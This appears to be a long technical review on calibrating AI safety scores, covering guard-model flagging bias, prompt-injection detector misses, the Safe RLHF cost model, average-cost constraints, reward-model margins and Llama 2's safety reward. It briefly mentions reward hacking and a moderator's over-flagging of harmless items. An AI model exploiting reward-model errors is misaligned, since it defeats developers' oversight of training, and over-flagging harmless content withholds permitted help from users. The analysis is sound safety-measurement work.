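A temperature cannot correct a bias towards flagging like that of Llama-3.1-8B. The model flagged 92% of harmful items and 85% of harmless ones, so only 52% of its flags were right in this balanced sample, although it was confident in most of them. Its ECE was therefore much lower on the harmful items (0.030) than on the harmless ones (0.730). Even a well-calibrated moderator would have a nonzero ECE on each class separately. If 70% of the items that it flags with a confidence of 0.7 are harmful, its flags on those harmful items are all correct, which leaves a gap of 0.3 between confidence and accuracy. But the size and direction of the difference for Llama show that its bias towards flagging is strong.

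Suppose, for simplicity, that Llama's confidence is 0.99 on every item and that its fitted temperature lowers this to 0.62. Llama classifies 54% of all items correctly, so the overall gap between confidence and accuracy is only 0.08. But it classifies 92% of the harmful items and 15% of the harmless ones correctly, so the gaps for those groups are 0.30 and 0.47. The temperature reduces the overall gap by making confidence too low on harmful items, while confidence on harmless ones remains far too high. In Hu's measurements, Llama's ECE after the correction was 0.118, more than twice that of any other model.

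A temperature changes no decisions at a cutoff of 0.5, so Llama would still give 85% of harmless items a risk above 0.5. An offset can bring some of those risks below 0.5. Suppose a moderator gives typical harmful items a score of 4 and typical harmless ones a score of 2.

| Correction | Risk of harmful item | Risk of harmless item |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| T = 9 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| T = 1, b = −3 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

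An analyst can fit the offset together with the sharpness by Platt scaling. Hu did not test this, but another experiment suggests that part of the bias behaves like an offset. When Hu swapped the letters, so that B meant "flag", Llama's false alarms on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%, while its misses rose only from 0% to 3%. OLMo changed in the opposite direction, with false alarms on Ethics rising from 3% to 73% and misses falling from 80% to 2%. Llama is apparently biased toward the letter A and OLMo toward the letter B, whatever the letters mean.

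If such a preference adds a constant a to the log-odds of option A, the flag score is s + a in the original order and s − a after the swap, where s is the score without the preference. Averaging the two scores removes a without any labels, but requires running the model twice. The preference may not be constant, though. A constant offset could lower one error rate only by raising the other, but on the WildGuard items the swap lowered both of Llama's error rates, from 68% to 36% for false alarms and from 21% to 12% for misses.

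The same problem arises in detectors for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to take control of an AI system. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) found that the detector PG2-86M gave the attacks it missed an average attack probability of only 0.011. Temperature scaling made these probabilities less extreme but brought none of the attacks above the 0.5 cutoff, and the ECE after scaling was still 0.571. An offset could bring them above the cutoff, along with every harmless text that has a similar score.

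That side effect is unavoidable, because Platt scaling with a positive kappa keeps texts in the order of their scores. To change that order, the developers would have to change the scorer or give it more information.

Unlike a temperature, an offset changes how the items rank by confidence, which is the distance of the risk from one half. This ranking matters when an operator sends the least confident items to human reviewers. In Hu's test, sending half of the items to reviewers reduced the error rate on the rest from 17% to 8% for Gemma, but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo and from 46% to 33% for Llama.

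Suppose three items have scores of 0.5, 3 and 6, and the least confident one, whose score is closest to zero, goes to a reviewer. Without an offset, that is the first item. With b = −3, the scores become −2.5, 0 and 3, so the second item goes instead. When a moderator flags too much, the truly doubtful items score well above its own midpoint, and an offset would send them to reviewers.

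## Giving the score a meaningful zero: the Safe RLHF cost model

The zero of a guard model's score comes from a verdict of safe or unsafe, but a score trained only on comparisons has an arbitrary zero, so it cannot show whether an answer is safe. Annotators record only which of two answers is worse, whether they are comparing two polite refusals or two recipes for poison.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) sets the zero point of its harm score by also collecting a safe or unsafe label for each answer. The method is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on scores learned from human judgements. A reward model scores helpfulness, and a separate cost model scores harm. In this section, the harm score is called the cost and written C. A higher cost means a more harmful answer, and a cost above zero counts as unsafe.

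### Labels and the boundary answer

Annotators first gave each prompt and answer a BeaverTails label, which is "safe" only if none of the 14 kinds of harm is present. They then ranked the answers to each prompt by harmfulness, and each ranking yields a set of comparisons. For a comparison between a more harmful answer h and a less harmful answer l, the loss is

−log sigmoid(C_h − C_l) − log sigmoid(s_h × C_h) − log sigmoid(s_l × C_l),

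where s is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. Training minimises the average over all comparisons.

Suppose h is unsafe with a cost of 2, and l is safe with a cost of −1. The comparison term is 0.05, and the label terms are 0.13 for h and 0.31 for l, for a total loss of 0.49. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the comparison term unchanged, but l now has a cost of 2, which raises its label term to 2.13 and the total to 2.18. The label terms therefore discourage the model from shifting the zero.

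Dai and colleagues show that the label terms are Bradley-Terry comparisons too, each between a real answer with cost C and a virtual answer exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. The virtual answer has a cost of 0, so the probability that the real answer is more harmful is sigmoid(C − 0), or sigmoid(C). An unsafe label counts as a win for the real answer, and a safe label as a loss. Nobody needs to write the virtual answer, because the formula uses only its cost. We can therefore read sigmoid(C) as the probability that an annotator would label the real answer unsafe, with a kappa of 1 and no offset. The boundary also gives all prompts the same zero.

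### How often the cost model is right

Dai and colleagues trained a language model in three rounds, with a new cost model in each, and then trained one more cost model on data from all three rounds. The table shows how often each cost model put a test answer on the correct side of zero and how often it ranked a pair of answers correctly.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
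| Correct side of zero | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |
| Correct ranking | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the underlying data set, gives the same 95.62% for the sign but 74.37% for the ranking, so one of the two ranking figures is probably a misprint. From the second round on, the prompts included new attacks on the model and the answers came from a model already trained to be safer, which may have put more answers close to the boundary.

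The 95.62% is surprisingly high, given that annotators agreed with each other on only 81.68% of safety labels in the larger version of BeaverTails. Overlap between training and test data may explain this. Most prompts in the smaller version have three answers, which form three comparisons. If Ji and colleagues split the data by comparison, the same answer and label could appear in both sets. The ranking figures also include easy pairs, because the annotation rules rank every unsafe answer as more harmful than every safe one. Accuracy on pairs whose answers have the same safety label is probably lower than 74%.

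Neither measure tests the sharpness, because rescaling the costs changes no sign or ranking.

### The implicit sharpness

Nobody sets kappa in this method, and the size of the costs depends on the labels, the comparisons, the loss weights and the length of training.

If the loss contained only the label terms, the best cost would be the logit of the probability of an unsafe label. The comparison term agrees with this for pairs that have different labels. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that an annotator labels two answers unsafe, and suppose that the labels are independent. When the labels differ, answer 1 is the unsafe one with probability

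p₁(1 − p₂)/[p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)] = sigmoid(logit(p₁) − logit(p₂)),

which is the Bradley-Terry prediction for those costs. When the labels are the same, the ranking reflects degrees of harm, and nothing ties its consistency to the label probabilities.

For example, suppose annotators label answer A unsafe 20% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, and always rank B as more harmful when the labels match. They then rank B as more harmful in 88% of comparisons, whereas the label probabilities alone would predict 73%. Minimising the full loss gives predicted risks of 0.15 for A and 0.45 for B, which are further apart than the true values of 0.20 and 0.40. A Platt curve fitted to new labels would correct them with a kappa of 0.63 and an offset of −0.29. Multiplying the label terms in the loss by five brings the predicted risks to 0.18 and 0.42, so choosing the loss weights also affects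 the sharpness.

The amount of training matters when all the labels for an answer agree, as they must if only one person labelled it. The loss then keeps falling as the cost moves away from zero, so without a penalty the cost keeps moving until training ends. Dai and colleagues trained each cost model for two passes through the data, and in the second and third rounds they added a penalty of 0.01 times the mean squared cost. If we ignore comparisons, this penalty stops the cost of an answer that everyone labels unsafe at about 3.4, a stated risk of 0.97.

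Costs can become much larger than that. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) reports average costs over five answers to each of 2,000 BeaverTails prompts. The average was 10.63 for an ordinary fine-tuned model and −11.64 for Beaver-v1, the model from Dai and colleagues' first round. As probabilities, these costs correspond to risks of 0.99998 and 0.00001.

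One rough test is to compare these numbers with the error rate. If a cost model is calibrated, the average of sigmoid(−|C|) equals the share of answers it puts on the wrong side of zero. The costs of the fine-tuned model's answers had a spread of 19.72, apparently a standard deviation. If those costs were normally distributed, the average would be about 2%, but the cost models in the table were wrong in 4% to 15% of cases. This suggests overconfidence, though the two figures come from different answers and possibly different cost models.

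A proper check needs new answers from the language model in use, labelled by several reviewers under the same 14 categories. The analyst can compare sigmoid(C) with the share of unsafe labels and fit kappa and b. A kappa near 1 and a b near 0 would confirm that sigmoid(C) can be read as a probability for that mix of answers. The larger version of BeaverTails has about three labels per answer, which is enough for a first test on held-out data. Even a curve that fits BeaverTails would need a new offset for ordinary traffic, because more than half the answers in the data set are unsafe.

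### Can a safe answer get a positive cost?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that the comparisons can overwhelm the labels. They consider two answers that are both labelled safe. Answer 1 has a fixed cost of −0.9. Answer 2 is slightly more harmful, and every comparison says so. With N comparisons and K labels, the part of the loss that depends on C₂ is

−N × log sigmoid(C₂ + 0.9) − K × log sigmoid(−C₂).

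The comparisons push C₂ up and the labels push it down. Setting the slope to zero gives

N/K = sigmoid(C₂) × [1 + exp(C₂ + 0.9)].

At C₂ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.525 × 3.72, or 1.95. Five answers to a prompt form ten pairs, so Pandit and colleagues take N/K to be 10/5 = 2. The cost of answer 2 then settles at 0.12, on the unsafe side of zero. With ten answers, N/K is 4.5 and the cost is 0.81.

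This result depends on treating all ten pairs as comparisons between answers 1 and 2, and all five labels as labels of answer 2. But answer 2 appears in only four of the pairs. In Dai and colleagues' loss, each comparison also includes a label term for each of its two answers, so answer 2 has one label term per comparison however many answers there are. Setting N = K gives C₂ = −0.45. With these weights, comparisons cannot push a safe answer above zero as long as the answers ranked below it in harmfulness have negative costs.

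The objection is stronger against the loss in *BeaverTails*, which averages the label terms over individual answers instead of comparisons. If all prompts have the same number of answers, each answer has twice as much comparison weight as label weight. If the other answers are all less harmful than answer 2 and have costs of −0.9, the cost of answer 2 is again 0.12, but this cost doesn't grow with the number of answers.

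Both calculations fix answer 1's cost at −0.9, although its labels and comparisons would lower it. If training fits the two costs together, with one label per comparison and the penalty from the later rounds, they settle at about −5.4 and −2.5. Doubling the weight of the comparison changes them only to −6.0 and −2.4. A real network cannot adjust each answer's cost separately, so it may not reach these values.

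The example also assumes that annotators always agree on the ranking. In BeaverTails they agreed on about 61% of harmlessness comparisons, roughly the rate expected if each annotator made the majority's choice 73% of the time. Using 73% instead of 100% in Pandit and colleagues' formula gives a cost of −0.66.

A developer who is still worried can increase the weight of the label terms. In the original example, a weight of 1.16 brings the cost of answer 2 to zero, and a weight of 2 brings it to −0.45. Since the weight also changes the implicit sharpness, the developer would have to recheck the calibration.

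Pandit and colleagues also tested the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF language model. It classed only 94 as safe, and human reviewers confirmed 86 of those. Pandit and colleagues' own cost model classed 786 as safe, and reviewers confirmed 714. The Safe RLHF cost model therefore recognised at most 12% of the safe answers. Pandit and colleagues attribute such false alarms partly to sensitive words, as when a refusal mentions that something is dangerous.

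The toy example can't explain errors this large, but a misplaced zero could, and an offset would correct it. The counts don't show how well the costs ranked the answers. They are also hard to reconcile with Liu, Zheng and Sun's measurements for Beaver-v1, which had an average of −11.64 and a spread of 10.14. If those values were normally distributed, only about an eighth of answers would be above zero. The prompts, the models or the way of running them must have differed.

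Pandit and colleagues' replacement is a Llama 2 model fine-tuned without comparisons, on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe, with a sigmoid output and log loss. Dropping comparisons removes the conflict between labels and rankings but also discards information about degrees of harm. Dai and colleagues found in an experiment that a safety classifier's raw scores were much less effective than the combined cost model at making a language model harmless.

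### Average cost and the probability of harm

Dai and colleagues' stated goal was a language model whose every response has a cost of at most zero. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this is hard to enforce because the condition covers every possible response. Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead. Their training subtracts a multiple of the cost from the helpfulness reward and raises that multiple whenever the average cost exceeds the limit.

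An average can hide frequent harm. Suppose 90% of answers have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of +5. The average is

0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4,

which meets a limit of zero, yet one answer in ten is unsafe. If 99% of answers cost +0.1 and 1% cost −10, the average is still below zero. In Liu, Zheng and Sun's experiments, the model they considered best had an average cost of −0.58 with a spread of 16.70. On a normal curve, about 49% of its answers would have positive costs.

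For the second and third rounds, Dai and colleagues lowered the limit to −3. This leaves less room for harmful answers, but a model could still meet the limit on average with costs of −5 in 90% of cases and +15 in the other 10%. The limit also depends on the implicit sharpness, because if a cost model doubled every cost, a limit of −3 would be equivalent to −1.5 on the old scale. The evidence that the training worked comes from human labels, with the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts falling from 53.08% for the original model to 2.45% after three rounds.

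Limiting the average of sigmoid(C) instead of C would limit how often answers are labelled unsafe, if the probabilities are calibrated. In the example with costs of −1 and +5, the average probability is 0.43 at kappa = 0.5, 0.34 at kappa = 1 and 0.21 at kappa = 2, so whether the model meets a limit of, say, 0.3 depends on the sharpness. Pandit and colleagues average a sigmoid output in this way and subtract a fixed penalty when the average exceeds the limit. They acknowledge that this enforces safety only in expectation, not for each answer. Human reviewers compared their model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts and judged its answer less harmful in 677 cases and more harmful in 455. This comparison does not measure how often either model gives harmful answers.

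Their method for choosing among finished answers does treat each one separately. It generates ten candidates and penalises any whose own cost exceeds the limit. In their tests, over 90% of the chosen answers were safe, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF.

### Confidence limits and limits on frequency

A measured average could be below the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a test on prompts that they kept out of training. They compute an upper confidence bound,

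average cost + t × standard deviation/sqrt(number of prompts),

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the accepted probability of error. If the bound is above zero, the method returns no model.

In 30 trials with an accepted error of 10%, the method never returned a model whose average cost was too high. This is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, so it narrowly supports the promised 10% error limit. In a single trial at each of five cost limits, the new method met all five, while Safe RLHF failed at the two strictest, −9 and −12. When GPT-4 judged the harmlessness of the two methods' answers to 100 prompts, the new method won on 46, Safe RLHF won on 29, and 25 were ties.

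The bound still applies to the average cost. If one answer in ten is unsafe, with the same costs of −1 and +5, the standard deviation is 1.8. A test on 4,000 prompts then gives an upper bound of −0.36 at 10% error, so the model passes. Chittepu and colleagues also trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the label terms. That training does not fix the zero, so whether a model passes depends partly on an arbitrary constant.

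Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit a frequency instead. They start with a set of safe answers and measure how far fine-tuning lowers the log-probability of each one. At most 5% of the answers may lose more than 0.1, which corresponds to a fall of about 10% in the answer's probability. Counting violations gives no gradient for training, so they replace the count with a ramp that is never smaller:

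max(1 + beta × (drop − 0.1), 0).

If the ramp averages at most 0.05, no more than 5% of the answers can exceed the threshold. With their beta of 10, the ramp is ten times any drop and zero for any improvement, so gains on some answers cannot cancel losses on others, even though the condition is still an average.

Entesari and Fazlyab tested this on three language models, using fine-tuning data that was half harmful examples, and report that it consistently outperformed earlier defences. The limit applies to the safety examples used in training, and estimates from small batches can let the model exceed it. The probability can also drop without any harm, since a model may just word its refusals differently.

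One could apply the same ramp to costs, as max(1 + beta × C, 0). For costs of −1 in 90% of cases and +5 in 10%, with beta = 1, the ramp averages 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, so a limit of 0.05 would reject the model that passed both tests of average cost. This guarantee would hold at any sharpness, because rescaling the costs only changes beta, but the zero would still have to be in the right place.

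## Preference rewards: from score margins to win probabilities

An ordinary reward model has no safety labels to set its zero point, so its scores cannot give the probability that an answer is harmful. The difference between two scores for the same prompt, called the margin, can give the probability that people would prefer one answer to the other. This win probability can be checked against new comparisons. If annotators prefer the higher-scoring answer in 80 of 100 pairs with a margin of 2, the calibrated probability is 0.80. A sigmoid with sharpness 1 gives 0.88, while a sharpness of log(0.80/0.20)/2, or about 0.69, gives 0.80.

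Converting a margin to a win probability requires no offset. Swapping the two answers reverses the margin's sign, and the two win probabilities must add up to 1. With a sigmoid, this holds at every margin only if b = 0. Temperature scaling fits only one number, so it is a natural choice here, although it was a poor one for single scores.

### The size of the margins

The Bradley-Terry loss pulls margins towards the right size, but small changes in training can alter that size without making the model any better at ranking. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, trained 60 small reward models on the same 99,926 pairs. They varied the loss function, the random seed and the target probability for the preferred answer. A hard target is 1 for every pair. Their soft targets ran from 0.905 to 0.995, and they assigned these in three ways:

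- each pair kept the target computed for it (intact);
- every pair from the same source got that source's average (uniform);
- the targets were shuffled among pairs from the same source (reassigned).

Lin and colleagues then fitted one temperature per model on 11,026 pairs and tested it on 11,535 pairs with different prompts. The table shows results for the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over three seeds. They measured margin size on the two sets of pairs combined, and the table gives it relative to the models with hard targets.

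| Targets | Margin size | Log loss after scaling | Brier score after scaling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1.00 | 0.514 | 0.172 | 73.6% |
| Soft, intact | 0.90 | 0.513 | 0.172 | 73.6% |
| Soft, uniform | 0.83 | 0.515 | 0.173 | 73.5% |
| Soft, reassigned | 0.82 | 0.515 | 0.172 | 73.6% |

Reassigned targets shrank the margins by up to 18% compared with hard targets, but the losses were almost the same once each model had its own temperature. With hard targets, the average margin was 1.49, which an unscaled sigmoid turns into a win probability of 0.82. A margin 18% smaller would give 0.77. An operator who used the same sharpness for both models would therefore treat the one with reassigned targets as less certain, although it ranks answers equally well.

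The margins contain information beyond the ranking. A forecast that gave every higher-scoring answer the same 73.6% chance of winning would have a log loss of 0.577 and a Brier score of 0.194. Lin and colleagues don't report the fitted temperatures or the ECE, so their results don't show how well calibrated the margins were before or after fitting.

### Fitted curves for pairs

The right sharpness can also be well above 1. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on users' reactions instead of annotators' comparisons. They took conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with language models, and used another language model to sort the users' follow-up messages into levels of satisfaction. Their reward model estimates the probability that an answer exceeds each of the lowest three of four levels. The score is 1 plus the sum of these three probabilities,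 so it lies between 1 and 4, and the margin between two answers cannot exceed 3.

Peng and colleagues used Platt scaling to turn margins into probabilities on RM-Bench Normal, a benchmark of answer pairs. They fitted the curve on half of the pairs and measured an ECE of 2.76% on the other half, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM. They define the margin as the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, which would make every outcome a win and leave the fit with no finite solution. They presumably used the size of the margin to predict whether the model had ranked the pair correctly. If they fitted ArmoRM's margins in the same way, its larger error must come from something other than scale, such as a curve that is not a sigmoid, or chance.

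About half of the pairs had a margin above 0.2, and the model ranked 87% of those correctly. An unscaled sigmoid gives a win probability of only 0.55 at a margin of 0.2 and 0.73 at a margin of 1. The fitted sharpness, which the paper does not report, was therefore almost certainly far above 1.

A sigmoid may also have the wrong shape. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, built a reward model for robots that looks at two camera images and a written goal, such as opening a door, and scores how close the robot is to achieving it. They trained it on pairs of moments from simulated tasks, using the loss

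log(1 + exp(−margin/2))

for a pair in which the first moment has the higher true reward. Because this loss divides the margin by 2, the conversion implied by training has a sharpness of 0.5. After training, they fitted a new temperature and, separately, an isotonic curve to part of their evaluation data. On the rest, the ECE was 0.043 with the temperature and 0.001 with isotonic regression.

That advantage is larger than a developer of safety scores should expect. Isotonic regression needs many labelled pairs, and Krack and colleagues could form an enormous number because the simulator supplies the true reward at every moment. The labels are also free of annotator disagreement. One recording yields many similar pairs, so if the two parts of the evaluation data shared recordings, which the paper doesn't rule out, 0.001 would be too optimistic for new recordings.

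### From pairs to the best of four

Developers often use a reward model to pick the best of several answers. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to this case. It gives an answer with score r a strength of exp(kappa × r), and the answer's chance of being best is its share of the total strength. For scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the top answer's chance is 0.64 at kappa = 1 and 0.46 at kappa = 0.5.

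*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can be calibrated on pairwise comparisons but not on full rankings. In one example, all six orders of three items are equally likely, but the model gives two opposite orders a probability of 1/3 each and the other four 1/12 each. Every pairwise probability is still one half, which is correct. But the model gives two of the items a 5/12 chance of coming first and the third a 1/6 chance, when each should have 1/3. A developer who uses a model to select the best of several answers should therefore test directly whether its probabilities of each answer being best are calibrated.

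They did so for reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four answers, one of them correct. They included only models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, didn't recalibrate them, and computed the ECE over all four answers' probabilities. (Their printed formula divides raw scores by their sum, which fails for negative scores, so they presumably exponentiated the scores first.) Models with a lower ECE tended to have a higher overall accuracy. Calibration was most strongly associated with accuracy on Safety and on Focus, which tests whether a model notices off-topic answers, and least with accuracy on mathematics and on following precise instructions.

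Thies and colleagues suggest that answers to safety and focus prompts can be more or less correct, so confidence can change more gradually with quality. But the association is between accuracy on safety prompts and calibration over all prompts, so a model could rank safety answers well and still be overconfident about them.

### How little of this concerns safety

The robot study has no safety data. Lin and colleagues fitted and tested their temperatures on preference pairs from two general datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 contain safety prompts, but neither Peng and colleagues nor Thies and colleagues report an ECE for those prompts alone.

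Overall ECE can be low even when errors on safety prompts are large. Peng and colleagues noticed that users often complain when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request, which makes the refusal look like a bad answer. They corrected 572 such labels in a data set of about 186,000. The table shows how often their smaller model ranked safety pairs correctly with and without this correction.

| | Refusal is better | Normal answer is better |
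|---|---|---|
| With the 572 corrections | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without them | 28.5% | 97.0% |

Suppose that the two kinds of pair are equally common and that the uncorrected model has a confidence of 0.63 in every ranking. Its overall accuracy is also 0.63, so its ECE is about zero. But within each kind of pair, its confidence differs from its accuracy by 34 percentage points. The model is usually wrong on the pairs where refusing is right, which are the ones that matter most for safety.

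### Winning a comparison and being harmless

Even a perfectly calibrated win probability only compares two answers and doesn't measure how safe either one is. Suppose annotators judge only harm, and the scores equal the log-odds of a "safe" label. If one answer has a 20% chance of being labelled harmful and the other 50%, the first wins with probability 0.80. If the chances are 1% and about 4%, the win probability is also 0.80. The margin is the same in both cases, but the winning answer's risk differs by a factor of 20. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs something that fixes the zero point of the scores, such as the safety labels in the cost model.

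Most reward models also combine harm with other qualities in one score. An annotator may prefer a detailed answer with one dangerous step to a vague but harmless one. The users in WildChat preferred help to a correct refusal, so a score that accurately predicts their satisfaction will favour some harmful answers.

Peng and colleagues suggest that an operator could filter out unacceptable answers with one score threshold for all prompts. In a test on 948 answers from WildChat, their model's scores separated the answers users liked from those they disliked better than conventional reward models did. Each of their training labels describes a single answer, so it makes sense that the scores are more comparable across prompts. But the same automatic method produced both the training and the test labels, which favours their model. The test also measured only how well the scores ranked the answers.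 Its labels record whether the user was satisfied, so the threshold would filter out unsatisfying answers, not necessarily unsafe ones.

### Different prompts and a changing model

A single fitted curve averages over every kind of prompt in the sample, just as it averages over languages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* gives the example that the same score may indicate different quality in coding and in creative writing. Margins have the same problem. Suppose the right sharpness is 2 for coding, where annotators mostly agree, and 0.5 for creative writing, where tastes differ. At a margin of 1, the better-scoring answer wins 88% of coding comparisons and 62% of writing comparisons, and a curve fitted to equal numbers of both gives 75%. If 90% of later comparisons are about writing, the average win rate at that margin falls to 65%, so the curve's 75% is too high even on average.

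In the robot study, Krack and colleagues trained their model on opening drawers but not on closing them. It ranked 93% of pairs correctly for opening but only 51% for closing, which is no better than guessing. They attribute much of this fall to the simulator, whose true reward for closing a drawer is nearly all-or-nothing. They did not measure calibration on the new task, but a curve fitted on the familiar tasks would still assign the same probability to a given margin, because the margin is its only input.

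Reinforcement learning creates a further problem because it changes the answers that the reward model scores. According to the guide, the scores drift during training, so a curve fitted on early answers becomes outdated. The following example shows why the right sharpness would probably fall.

Suppose each score is the answer's true quality, in log-odds, plus an error, and that both follow normal curves. Among the original model's answers, quality has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.25. A margin of 2 then corresponds to an average difference in quality of

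2 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6,

or a win probability of about 0.83. Training favours answers with high scores, including those that score highly by mistake. If the remaining answers differ less in quality (a variance of 0.25) and more in error (a variance of 1), the same margin corresponds to a difference of only 0.4 and a win probability of about 0.60. The right sharpness has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2, although nobody has changed the reward model.

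The guide suggests using separate calibration samples for different kinds of prompt, or recalibrating repeatedly. It notes that the labels are expensive because turning a single score into a probability requires absolute judgements of quality. Win probabilities are cheaper to maintain because the developer only needs annotators to compare some of the model's recent answers.

### The safety reward of Llama 2

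Developers also use sigmoids during training, where the resulting number is used to adjust the model and no operator reads it as a risk. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential example from Meta, describes two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Both were trained on comparisons, and the safety model had an extra loss for telling safe answers from unsafe ones. A sigmoid put their scores between 0 and 1, with higher values for better answers.

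The combined reward used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as likely to draw an unsafe answer or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the 0.15 cutoff were unsafe (precision), and 55% of all unsafe answers fell below it (recall).

These figures allow a weak test of calibration. If the safety score were the probability that an answer is safe, more than 85% of the answers scoring below 0.15 should be unsafe. The measured precision of 89% is consistent with this. But many of those answers probably had scores near zero, which would imply an average risk well above 0.89, so the scores could still have been overconfident. The precision would also be much lower where harm is rare. If half of the test answers were unsafe, the same error rates would give a precision of about 8% on a set where only 1%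 of answers are unsafe.

Before training on the combined score, Meta undid the sigmoid with a logit and then whitened the result, which means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Meta's stated reasons were stability and a proper balance with the penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original one. Suppose the score is sigmoid(kappa × r + b), where r is the raw score, kappa is the sharpness and b is the offset. The logit turns it back into kappa × r + b, and whitening removes both kappa and b. If both reward models had the same kappa and b, these values would affect the training reward only through the 0.15 cutoff, which corresponds to a raw score of (−1.73 − b)/kappa.

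Whitening cannot remove a difference between the two models' scales, because it treats their scores as one set. Switching between the models can also rank an answer flagged as unsafe above a safe one. For example, an answer to an untagged prompt might have a safety score of 0.14. The cutoff flags it as unsafe, so the reward uses this score, whose logit is −1.8. A second answer is safe but has a helpfulness score of 0.05, whose logit is −2.9, so it gets the lower reward. How often this happens depends on the relative sharpness of the two models.

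### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang and colleagues, who proposed scoring each answer against a reference answer, derive a different use of the sigmoid from a goal for the trained model. Reinforcement learning for language models usually maximises the average reward minus beta times a measure of how far the model has moved from the original one (the Kullback-Leibler divergence). The best possible model under this rule gives each answer a probability proportional to

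original probability × exp(reward/beta).

Suppose the developer wants the answers that the original model would give if we kept only the good ones. By Bayes' rule, each answer's probability should then be proportional to

original probability × P(good).

With beta = 1, the two expressions match if the reward is log P(good). If "good" means that people would prefer the answer to the reference, the Bradley-Terry model gives P(good) = sigmoid(r − r_ref), and the reward becomes

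log sigmoid(r − r_ref).

Other values of beta raise P(good) to the power 1/beta. With beta = 0.5, for example, an answer's weight is the chance that it would pass the same test twice.

Subtracting the reference score is essential because the log-sigmoid is nonlinear. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the differences between raw rewards unchanged, but it changes the differences between transformed rewards. Centred scores of 1 and −1 give transformed rewards that differ by exactly 1. If both scores are 5 points too high, at 6 and 4, the transformed rewards differ by only 0.016, and training barely favours the better answer.

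The transformed reward has a slope of 1 − sigmoid(r − r_ref), which is the estimated probability that the answer is not good. The slope is 0.88 for an answer 2 points below the reference and 0.12 for one 2 points above it, so training concentrates on poor answers. Wang and colleagues argue that the transformation also reduces reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit errors in the reward model, because very high scores earn little extra reward.

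### Good on every measure

The logarithm also gives a meaning to sums. If an answer has centred scores r₁ for helpfulness and r₂ for harmlessness, then

log sigmoid(r₁) + log sigmoid(r₂) = log[P(helpful) × P(harmless)].

The sum therefore ranks answers by their chance of being good on both measures, if the two judgements are independent. A sum of raw scores has no such meaning, and it lets a high score on one measure make up for a very low score on the other.

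Here, independence only has to hold for a given prompt and answer. Helpfulness and harmlessness can still be correlated across answers. Once the answer is fixed, the remaining uncertainty is how people will judge it, so the assumption fails if, for example, strict annotators are strict about both qualities. If both probabilities are 0.5, their product is 0.25. The true chance that someone approves of both qualities is 0.5 if the same people approve of both, and zero if approval of one always goes with disapproval of the other. The assumption matters less when one probability is high and the other is low. With probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, the product is 0.105, and the true chance cannot exceed 0.12.

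The result also depends on the scale of the scores. The table gives the summed log-sigmoid rewards of four answers after their centred scores are multiplied by kappa.

| kappa | Scores +2 and −2 | Scores 0 and 0 | Scores +3 and −1 | Scores +0.5 and +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1.45 | −1.39 | −1.21 | −1.27 |
| 0.5 | −1.63 | −1.39 | −1.18 | −1.15 |
| 1 | −2.25 | −1.39 | −1.36 | −0.95 |
| 2 | −4.04 | −1.39 | −2.13 | −0.63 |

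The first two answers tie when their raw scores are added. After the transformation, the balanced answer is ahead by 0.87 at kappa = 1, but by only 0.06 at kappa = 0.25. A beta of 0.1 multiplies these gaps by ten before the exponential. The best possible model would therefore raise the odds of the balanced answer against the lopsided one by a factor of about 5,900 at kappa = 1 and 1.9 at kappa = 0.25.

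The order of the other two answers depends on kappa. The lopsided answer, which has the higher raw sum (2 against 1), is ahead at kappa = 0.25, but the balanced answer is ahead at the larger values. As with averages of sigmoids, the result follows the raw scores when kappa is small. When kappa is large, scores above the reference add almost nothing to the sum, so it measures how far an answer falls below the reference. For a developer who trains on helpfulness and harmlessness, the choice of kappa therefore determines how much extra helpfulness can compensate for harm.

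Krack and colleagues point out that multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which behaviour is best. This is true of plain reinforcement learning. If training also penalises moving away from the original model, multiplying the reward has the same effect as dividing the penalty's weight, beta, by the same number, so a developer can undo it by adjusting beta. But adjusting beta cannot undo a rescaling inside a log-sigmoid, because that rescaling changes how the answers rank.

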